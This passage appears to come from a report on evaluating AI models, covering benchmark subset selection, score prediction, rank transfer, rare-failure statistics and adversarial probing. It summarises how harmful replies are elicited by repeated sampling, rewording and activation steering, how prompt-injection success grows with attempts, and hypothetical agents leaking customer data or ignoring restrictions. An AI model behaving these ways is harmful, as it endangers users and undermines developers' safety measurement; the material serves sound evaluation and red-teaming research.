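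Here *θ* is the AI model's ability, *β* is the task's difficulty, and *α* is the task's "discrimination", which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Setting *α* to 1 gives the simpler Rasch model. Under Rasch, an AI model of ability 1 passes a task of difficulty 1 half the time, a task of difficulty −1 about 88% of the time, and a task of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. Researchers estimate these parameters together from a table of which earlier AI models passed which tasks.

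A result on a task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing. The amount of information is *α*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of passing. With *α* = 1, this is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for a task it passes 99% of the time, so one result on the first gives about as much information as 25 results on the second. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) therefore favours tasks that about half of earlier agents passed.

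Polo, Weber and colleagues brought this approach to language models in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), using item response theory to find small sets of examples that could replace a large benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) follows them in choosing one subset from past results and reusing it for later versions of an agent. It treats choosing the tasks and reconstructing the full score as separate problems. Once researchers know each task's difficulty, they can estimate a new model's ability from the subset and calculate its chance of passing each task they skipped. In adaptive testing, they choose each task based on the model's earlier answers.

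Reconstructing the full-benchmark score matters because scores on the informative tasks alone are distorted. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and every agent passes the same 40 and fails another 40. On the remaining 20, agent A passes 15 and agent B passes 10. They score 55% and 50% on the full benchmark, but 75% and 50% on the 20 informative tasks. The order is right, but the gap is five times too wide. The 20 tasks are enough for an evaluator who wants only the order, and they take a fifth of the work.

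The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that even planning involves two distinct abilities. If a new model is strong in one and weak in the other, a subset that overrepresents one of them will rate the model too high or too low. The method also predicts only how a model would score on the full benchmark. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), a study of adaptive testing, explicitly assumes that the full benchmark measures the capability the user cares about.

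### Does clever selection beat a random draw?

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks for AI agents, plus one that uses other agents' past results, on ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. The study used published records of which tasks each agent had solved, and measured how far the agent's pass rate on a chosen fifth of the tasks was from its full score. The table shows the typical error in percentage points on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the programming contest USACO, and CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce scientific results. The last column shows the number of failures among the 100 tasks chosen from SWE-bench Verified.

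| How the tasks were chosen | Error, SWE-bench Verified | Error, USACO | Error, CORE-Bench Hard | Failures found, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 27.4 |
| In turn from groups of similar tasks | 1.8 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 29.0 |
| Closest to a 50% pass rate among other agents | 12.6 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Hardest, as judged by an AI model on several factors | 25.8 | 29.3 | 15.6 | 53.0 |

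The random draw is about as accurate as theory predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, the median agent fails 27.2% of the tasks, and at that rate the formulas above give an average error of 4.8 points for 50 tasks, 3.2 for 100 and 1.6 for 250. Asgari and colleagues measured 5.0, 3.3 and 1.6. A random sample needs to be fairly large in absolute terms. A fifth of the 50 airline-service tasks in TAU-bench is only 10 tasks, and the typical error for a sample that size was 10.8 points.

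The method testers call "category partition" groups tasks by features such as their software project, their length, and whether they include an error message, then chooses from the groups in turn. It had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks. For one agent, GPT-5.2 Codex, it cut the cost of SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47 and missed the full score by 0.8 points. Across all ten benchmarks it was significantly better than random selection, but it did much worse on USACO. It picks the same tasks every time, so an unlucky choice affects every agent. An evaluator can calculate the likely error of a random sample in advance, but can do this for category partition only if similar agents have already attempted the full benchmark.

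Tasks of medium difficulty pull every score towards 50%. They made agents look worse on SWE-bench Verified, where most agents do well, and better on CORE-Bench Hard, where the median agent fails 77% of the tasks. Asgari and colleagues used the raw pass rate on the chosen tasks without correcting for difficulty, so their result shows that the correction is necessary but doesn't refute *tinyBenchmarks* or its successors.

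Selecting the hardest tasks gave a useless estimate of the score but found 53 failures, nearly twice as many as a random draw. A developer who wants to repair an agent would prefer those failures to an accurate score. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts involve the same trade-off between estimating performance accurately and finding more failures.

### From cheap questions to expensive tasks

Running an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19 per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly $600 for all 500 tasks. A multiple-choice science question costs about a cent. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on four agent benchmarks from 100 short questions that need no tools or agent software.

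The researchers started with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, planning and following instructions. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results matched their ranking on the agent benchmark. They chose some of the 100 questions by this measure alone, and the rest by also favouring questions that captured the main differences between models across the whole pool. They then used a linear formula to predict a model's agent score from its results on the chosen questions.

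With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. To guard against this, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and then predicted the omitted model's score. They also repeatedly resampled the agent tasks to account for noise in the scores. Without this resampling, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points. In the results below, a rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

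| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

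PACE has its smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, 2.1 points, but also its weakest rank correlation. A simpler method that Song and colleagues tried as a baseline was off by only 2.8 points on average, even though its rank correlation was just 0.15. The models' scores must be so close together that even a poor method can predict them with little error. PACE's error is smaller than the baseline's, but most of its apparent accuracy comes from the closeness of the scores.

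The 14 models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. Many are closely related to another model in the set. When the researchers left out Opus 4.6, for example, they could still fit the formula to Opus 4.5. Song and colleagues warn that the error may grow for a new model with a different design or training. All the agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands, so the formula predicts how a model will do inside that software.

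The chosen questions give another reason for caution. To predict bug fixing, which involves only text, PACE selected 34 questions about web pages shown as images and 29 visual puzzles. Song and colleagues explain that these questions happen to separate the leading models most sharply. They can support a forecast as long as visual skills and bug fixing keep improving together. But a developer could train a model on visual puzzles, which would raise its predicted score without improving its bug fixing.

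*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks from the scores that models already have. It also tries to estimate when a prediction can be trusted, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. An evaluator could then spend money on running the benchmarks with the least reliable predictions.

### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something separate?

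Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or customer service at a bank. If they measured something that general knowledge tests miss, they might better predict how models perform in jobs. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined four of these benchmarks and eight others, using scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting, that had scores on all twelve.

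Zhu fixed the hypotheses beforehand, then ran a structural test and a predictive test. The structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A factor counts only if it is stronger than nearly all those found in random data of the same shape. Only one factor passed, so the four work benchmarks do not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the strongest accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes almost any two benchmarks look related.

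In the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. One forecast used their simple average, and the other used the three factors. The comparison is

$$\Delta\text{MSE}=\text{MSE}_{\text{average}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{factors}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions, on a scale that gives every benchmark a variance of 1. The difference was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so the factors predicted better. The average already explained 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks, and the factors raised this to 81%.

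The structural test showed no separate factor for the work benchmarks, but the predictive test showed that a single average loses some information about them. Zhu argues that a slight pattern can improve a forecast without being strong enough to count as a factor. However, the improvement appeared with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. It was also at least as large for the eight ordinary benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of anything particular to paid work. When predicting each work benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, and acknowledges that withholding all four at once would be a sharper test.

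Neither test compares a score with anything outside the leaderboard, so a benchmark of banking tasks could pass both and still poorly predict how an agent performs in a bank.

### Does the order survive when the tasks change?

The best-known evidence for trusting benchmark rankings comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that existing models' accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost exactly the same. He compares such a benchmark to a compass, which shows the direction of progress but can't certify that a system is ready for use. He treats the result as proof that rankings can hold, but not that they always will, because it came from only one kind of change, a new and harder sample of the same task.

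For current agents the evidence is thinner and less reassuring. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, report on a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked some of the entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. In the planning track, the rank correlation across 20 teams was 0.69, and scores fell by an average of 11.3 points. That resembles the ImageNet result, with a looser hold on the order. In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but it rests on 13 teams, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking may have been worthless there, or moderately useful. (Patel and colleagues also cite Recht's study as showing that ranks fall, but it was the scores that fell.)

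The same paper describes larger changes of task within industrial maintenance. On one benchmark, agents passed 84.1% of the tasks about bearings but 42.7% of the tasks about motors in the same format. When the researchers reworded requests as vaguely as an operator might, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. A score on bearings doesn't carry over to motors. These averages don't show whether the best agent for bearings is also the best for motors.

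Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by "predictive validity", by which they mean how well an agent's rank on one set of tasks forecasts its rank on another. They would test this with held-out tasks, with a whole category of equipment left out, and with reworded requests. Their suggested score for an agent *c* is

$$PV(c)=\alpha\,\bar Y_c-\beta\,\sigma_c-\gamma\,\text{IQR}_c$$

where *Ȳ* is its average score, *σ* is how much its rank moves between the new sets of tasks, and IQR is the spread of its scores on individual tasks. An agent with a slightly lower average could therefore come out ahead by being steadier. Nobody has yet fitted the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* or run the full experiment. The proposal is also narrower than its name suggests, because the hidden tasks belong to the same family of benchmarks. Patel and colleagues say that they have no data linking these rankings to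 outcomes in real plants, such as false alarms or how often operators overrule the agent.

Rankings can also change when the same tasks are graded more accurately. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews studies of SWE-bench in which some accepted solutions were wrong or had leaked into the task description. After one correction, an agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4%. In another study, stricter automatic tests changed the ranking in roughly 25% to 41% of cases. A subset that perfectly reproduced the original ranking would also have reproduced its errors.

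A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once it is "saturated", meaning that they solve nearly all of its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether records of how models solved easy tasks can predict their ability on harder ones. Another AI model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers based their predictions on its judgments. For 16 models, the squared error was about a fifth of what they got from the scores alone. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which came out in early 2025, because the method relied on signs of skill learned from older models.

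These results suggest that a ranking of agents carries over to new tasks when the gaps between their scores are large compared with the sampling error, the tasks draw on the same skills, and nobody has trained an agent for the test. The leading coding agents score too close together to meet the first condition, whatever subset an evaluator chooses. Preserving the level of the scores is harder, because it requires a random draw of tasks or a correction that has worked on similar agents. Even then, the result applies only to the collection the tasks came from.

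### From a score to a decision

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares improvements on seven coding benchmarks with changes in users' ratings of agents on similar work. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, larger benchmark gains tended to go with larger gains in ratings, with a correlation of 0.66. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was −0.11. Neither figure is precise with only seven benchmarks, but they don't support the idea that a benchmark gain reliably carries over to users. Trials with real users can test that idea more directly.

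A more basic difficulty would remain even if scores were exact. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) sets it out formally. Let *E* be the function that gives the benchmark evidence for each candidate system, and *D* the function that gives the right decision about it, such as "deploy" or "reject". The evidence settles the decision only if there is some rule *φ* for which

$$D=\phi\circ E$$

In other words, the right decision must be the same for any two systems with the same evidence. Suppose two coding agents solve exactly the same 400 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but one copies customers' account details into log files when it works on banking software and the other doesn't. A bank should reject the first agent but could accept the second. The paper calls a group of systems with the same evidence but different right decisions a "mixed fiber".

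No further calculation with the same results can separate the two agents. They would still be tied if the bank converted the results into an ability score, corrected for difficulty or averaged the results more carefully. A well-chosen subset can't help either, because it contains nothing that isn't already in the full benchmark.

This is a strict standard, and people reasonably act on less. If most agents with high coding scores had also handled customer data safely, a high score would be some evidence of safety, just as visual puzzles are some evidence about bug fixing. The bank would be assuming that the new agent fits the pattern of past ones, which may be good enough for a small trial that the bank can stop. Koyejo points out that a regulator often has no such trial to rely on, and that developers will aim at whatever test the regulator writes into a rule.

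*Deployment-complete benchmarking* recommends measuring how much more evidence is needed to break the remaining ties, and what it would cost to collect. In this example, it would be fairly cheap. The bank could have both agents make a few repairs to a copy of its own software that contains invented customer records, then search the logs for the customers' names.

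## What can a sample say about failures too rare to appear in it?

Suppose the bank has one of its coding agents make 20 repairs, searches the logs and finds no customer names. The agent may never leak names, but an agent that leaks them in one repair out of ten would still produce 20 clean repairs about 12% of the time. Even a million clean replies can't rule out a rarer failure, and a popular chatbot writes so many replies that such a failure would still matter. Statisticians can work out how much a clean sample rules out, and researchers have tried several ways of learning more from it.

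### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For the bank's 20 repairs, the rule gives 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%).

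If a sample of a million replies contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million. For a chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day, that means up to 300 failures a day. There may be far fewer, or none, but the sample can't show whether that is so.

Now take a failure with a probability of one in ten million. The chance that a million replies contain no example is

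$$(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

so the sample misses it about 90% of the time, although it would happen about ten times a day in use. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, an evaluator needs about 30 million clean replies. One failure among them raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator then needs about 47 million replies with no second failure.

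The model also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in ten million replies has a 5% chance of getting through 30 million without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285 million.

These bounds assume that someone notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. That is nearly seven times the bound that the rule of three gives for 700,000 conversations, because it allows for an audit that needs ten examples to detect a new kind, and for up to ten new kinds at once.

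### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers who write flight-control software have long aimed for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) both concluded that testing alone could not establish reliability at this level.

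Littlewood and Strigini put the point in terms of what a clean record lets us expect. If an engineer starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, a uniform prior) and sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is

$$P=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. A failure-free record therefore supports high confidence only over a period much shorter than the record. An engineer who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof about the code, and it is hard to quantify how much that evidence adds.

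Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a very small number, but this is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as the original problem. An AI developer may be tempted to multiply in the same way. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 times and a filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000, the product is one in ten million. That figure is right only if the filter is no more likely to miss the dangerous replies the model still gives after training than it is to miss other dangerous replies.

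Testing a chatbot is faster than testing an aircraft, because a reply takes seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A test of thirty million replies would be large but feasible. At 100 million replies a day, users would generate that many in about seven hours, so a developer can learn about rare failures soon after release, but users are exposed to those failures in the process.

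### Rare questions and rare answers

A failure may be rare because few people ask the question that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a common question. Most tests collect one reply per question and can't distinguish these cases. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each, without any special wording to get past the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once over 10,000 replies. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

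The repeated attempts also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had about 1,000 replies, and to more requests after that.

A model may refuse two requests that carry very different risks. One might produce a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. An evaluator who measures these probabilities learns something from every refusal, and can check whether the probabilities follow a pattern that continues beyond the sample.

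### Extrapolating from the worst questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such a pattern to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability", *p*. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with *p* and can take any value, so a straight line drawn through the scores never predicts a probability above 1. Next they rank the queries in the test set and take the ten highest scores. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, they fit the line

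$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

and extend it. The worst of *n* queries should sit near the score at which *S* = 1/*n*, which gives *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, with *a* negative.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Taking ten times as many queries shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line in *ψ* means each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries and seen only refusals would forecast that the worst query in 100,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

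The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

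To test the method, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for much larger sets, up to 1,000 times the size. They compared this forecast with a "log-normal" one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows each forecast's average error as a factor, converted from a logarithmic scale.

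| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| The elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| The share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| The chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query | 19 | 333 |

The line is clearly better, especially for the share of dangerous queries, but an average error of a factor of 47 is large. Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries from a test set of 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. For the average error to be 47, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts are usually informative, but a developer can't tell in advance which will be the occasional useless ones. The line is also fitted to only ten points, and Jones and colleagues warn that the result can depend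 on which queries are in the test set.

The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because underestimating failures is the worse mistake in a safety decision. The line's forecast of the worst query's probability was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast.

Most of these results come from calculating the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This is quicker than collecting replies, but it ignores every other way the model could reveal the information. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real replies and searched them for a telltale word. The average error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5, though this trial extrapolated over a shorter range, to at most 10,000 queries. In cases where no query in the test set had reached a 50% chance of success but one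 in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

The line also assumes that the tail is smooth, so that the ten worst queries in the test are milder versions of the worst ones in use. But a model might refuse every request for a certain poison except those in one obscure format, which it nearly always answers. If one query in ten million uses that format, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and nobody could detect the failure from the other queries' scores. When Jones and colleagues plotted the probabilities from real replies, many of the tails, but not all, were close to straight.

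### Looking where failures are likely

Another approach is to oversample likely failures and then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this to help Deployment Simulation reach rarer failures.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, samples some more heavily than others, and weights each group by its true share. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve deleting files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones in 1 of every 10,000 such tasks. A random sample of 100,000 tasks contains about 1,000 deletion tasks and will probably show no failure. If the evaluator instead draws 90,000 deletion tasks and 10,000 others, about 9 failures should appear, and the estimated rate over all tasks is

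$$0.01\times\frac{9}{90{,}000}+0.99\times\frac{0}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The evaluator has measured a one-in-a-million failure rate with 100,000 tasks. But the 10,000 other tasks, which produced no failures, rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000, about 300 times the estimate. A plain random sample of 100,000 would have given a bound ten times tighter for those tasks. Stratified sampling therefore gives a precise estimate where the evaluator expected trouble, but a weaker guarantee everywhere else.

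Importance sampling applies the same idea to replies. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by "activation steering", which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards compliance. They collect *k* replies from the unsafe copy and calculate

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model writes the reply *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe copy writes it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. Say the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the copy does so half the time. If each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely from the copy, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Out of 500 replies from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The real model would have produced no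 harmful reply in 500 attempts about 95% of the time.

Real replies don't all have the same ratio, and a few with very large weights can dominate the sum. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the copy with the real model, or let the real model take over after the first part of the reply. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But they left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so the agreement wasn't tested on the rarest failures. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

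They also measured how much the wording of a request matters. Another AI model reworded each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, and one of the rewordings raised it to 19%. The risk measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk for another.

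Angell and colleagues argue that many such measurements together can still forecast the highest probability of harm in a new set of queries. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of measured queries whose probability of harm is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ. When the researchers measured 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70%, the forecasts fitted well. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of one they had already measured, whereas real users would also ask about new subjects.

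### How good are the samplers?

The accuracy of an importance-sampling estimate depends on how well the unsafe copy reproduces the real model's failures. If the real model fails in two ways and the copy reproduces only one, the estimate will usually leave out the other. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well current methods reproduce a model's own rare behaviour.

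To know the right answers, the researchers generated 50 million replies to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total, using a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each reply was at most 50 tokens (roughly, word fragments) long. They labelled the replies for behaviours that a program can recognise, such as swearing, a Chinese character in an English conversation, or a mention of goblins. From these they built 21 tasks, each for a behaviour with a probability between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. Each method had to build a sampler that produces the behaviour at least 10% of the time, and they compared its output with the real examples.

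No method reproduced the behaviour faithfully with little compute. Telling the model to show the behaviour, or steering it, takes little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and were still very different from the original model's behaviour. For example, when asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model occasionally gave an ordinary explanation that contained a swear word, while the steered model produced swear words in the middle of gibberish. Fine-tuning the model on real examples worked better when the compute budget was large, but someone first has to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which these methods are supposed to avoid. None of the more elaborate training methods that Xun and colleagues took from earlier work was clearly better than this simple fine-tuning.

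When the samplers were used to estimate probabilities, the best prompt-based methods were wrong by a factor of roughly 20 to 90. Fine-tuning came within a factor of about 4 at its largest budget. It matched the prompt-based methods only after about a million runs, and by then plain counting would have found about ten examples of even the rarest behaviour, enough to estimate its rate to within about 30%. Both approaches were therefore worse than counting for these tasks. They would be useful for failures too rare to count, but their estimates would be harder to check there.

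The errors also tend to go in the dangerous direction. The number of draws needed for an accurate estimate is about

$$\frac{e^{D}}{q(S)}$$

where *q*(*S*) is how often the sampler shows the behaviour and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the sampler covers the real examples. With *D* = 3 and a sampler that succeeds half the time, 40 draws are enough. With *D* = 15, it takes more than 6 million. Among samplers that needed fewer than the 960 draws Xun and colleagues allowed, the median estimate was only about 7% too low. The rest mostly underestimated the rate, and the more draws they needed, the larger the underestimate. Some of the tiny probabilities that Angell and colleagues report, such as 5 in a trillion for one request, could be too low for this reason.

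The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Steering met the 10% requirement on every prompt for some behaviours, including swearing, and on none for others, including goblins, regardless of how rare the behaviour was. Angell and colleagues mostly steered models away from refusing, for which earlier researchers had found a suitable vector, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar failure can't count on finding one. Xun and colleagues also tested two more serious behaviours in longer replies, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a human body, and every method did worse on these than on the main tasks.

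*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead uses multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare failure in stages. At each stage, the evaluator keeps the samples that come closest to failing and generates variations on them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the samples, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The paper applies this method to the model's internal activations, and its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that a fitted distribution matches the true one. Which estimator is best depends on how the researchers count the computation used. Splitting also needs a measure of how close a sample is to failing, and Xun and colleagues point out that many behaviours, such as an agent trying to hack a website, either happen or don't and so have no such measure.

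### When the trials aren't independent and the traffic changes

Even the rule of three, which needs no sampler or fitted line, assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator collects a million replies by giving a model 10,000 prompts 100 times each, and sees no failures. If some prompts reliably cause a failure, the repeats add no information about how common those prompts are, so the result limits their share to 3 in 10,000, not 3 in a million. For an agent that takes 500 actions per task, a bound of 3 failures per million actions still allows a failure in about one task in 670. Actions within a task aren't independent either, because an agent that has ignored one restriction may well ignore the next, so the evaluator should count tasks rather than actions.

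The bound also applies only to the mix of queries in the sample. If a popular website recommended the second wording that Angell and colleagues tested on Phi-4, the model's failure rate would rise sharply even though the model hadn't changed. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as new queries arrive, which would let a developer follow a gradual change.

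A new kind of use is harder to deal with. Williams and colleagues accept that if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out, even stratified sampling of those conversations won't be enough. When a developer lets its chatbot make payments for the first time, it has no earlier conversations in which a payment could have gone wrong, so it can't use them to estimate how often payments will fail, however many clean replies they contain.

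## What does trying to make a model fail show about its normal use?

A developer can create situations in which a chatbot's payments might go wrong, rather than wait for that to happen in use. For example, it could give testers a dummy bank account and pay them to get the chatbot to send money it shouldn't. This is called adversarial probing, and it can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss. It is much harder to estimate how often customers will run into these failures.

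### What one failure establishes

Suppose a tester gets the chatbot to pay the wrong account on the 40th try. The developer learns that this model, with these tools and instructions, can make that mistake when a skilled person tries 40 times to cause it. But the developer can't conclude that the chatbot will get one payment in 40 wrong, because customers don't behave like the tester.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) accept this use of probing, which they call an "existence proof". They object to how researchers often compare "attack success rates", the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, to show that one model is safer than another. They argue that such a rate is meaningful only if the testers specify what counts as success, the attackers' goals and how common each one is, and the conditions of the attack,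 including the number of attempts. Published studies are often vague about these.

### One model, many success rates

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Testers put ten harmful requests to a model. It always refuses six of them, has a 1% chance of complying with each of three others, and has a 20% chance of complying with the last. The testers count a request as a success if the model complies at least once.

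| Requests in the test | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.3% | 11.8% | 29.0% |
| Only the four it sometimes answers | 5.8% | 29.5% | 72.5% |
| Only the one it answers most often | 20.0% | 89.3% | about 100% |

All nine figures describe the same model, but none is the rate at which it complies in normal use. To calculate that rate, the developer also needs to know how often users make these requests. If one conversation in 100,000 contains one of the ten requests, all ten are equally common, and users ask only once, the model complies in about 2.3 of every 10 million conversations.

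Attacks on real models also succeed more often with more effort. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The actual figures are lower probably because some targets fail within a few attempts while others withstand many.

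*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a regular pattern that earlier researchers found in such results. If ASR(*k*) is the average success rate when attackers get *k* attempts, then

$$-\log \text{ASR}(k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Fitting them to Gray Swan's first two figures gives a forecast of 68% for a hundred attempts, quite close to the actual 63%. A developer might therefore be able to estimate what a more patient attacker would achieve, although three points are a weak test of the pattern. The developer would still have to guess how patient real attackers are.

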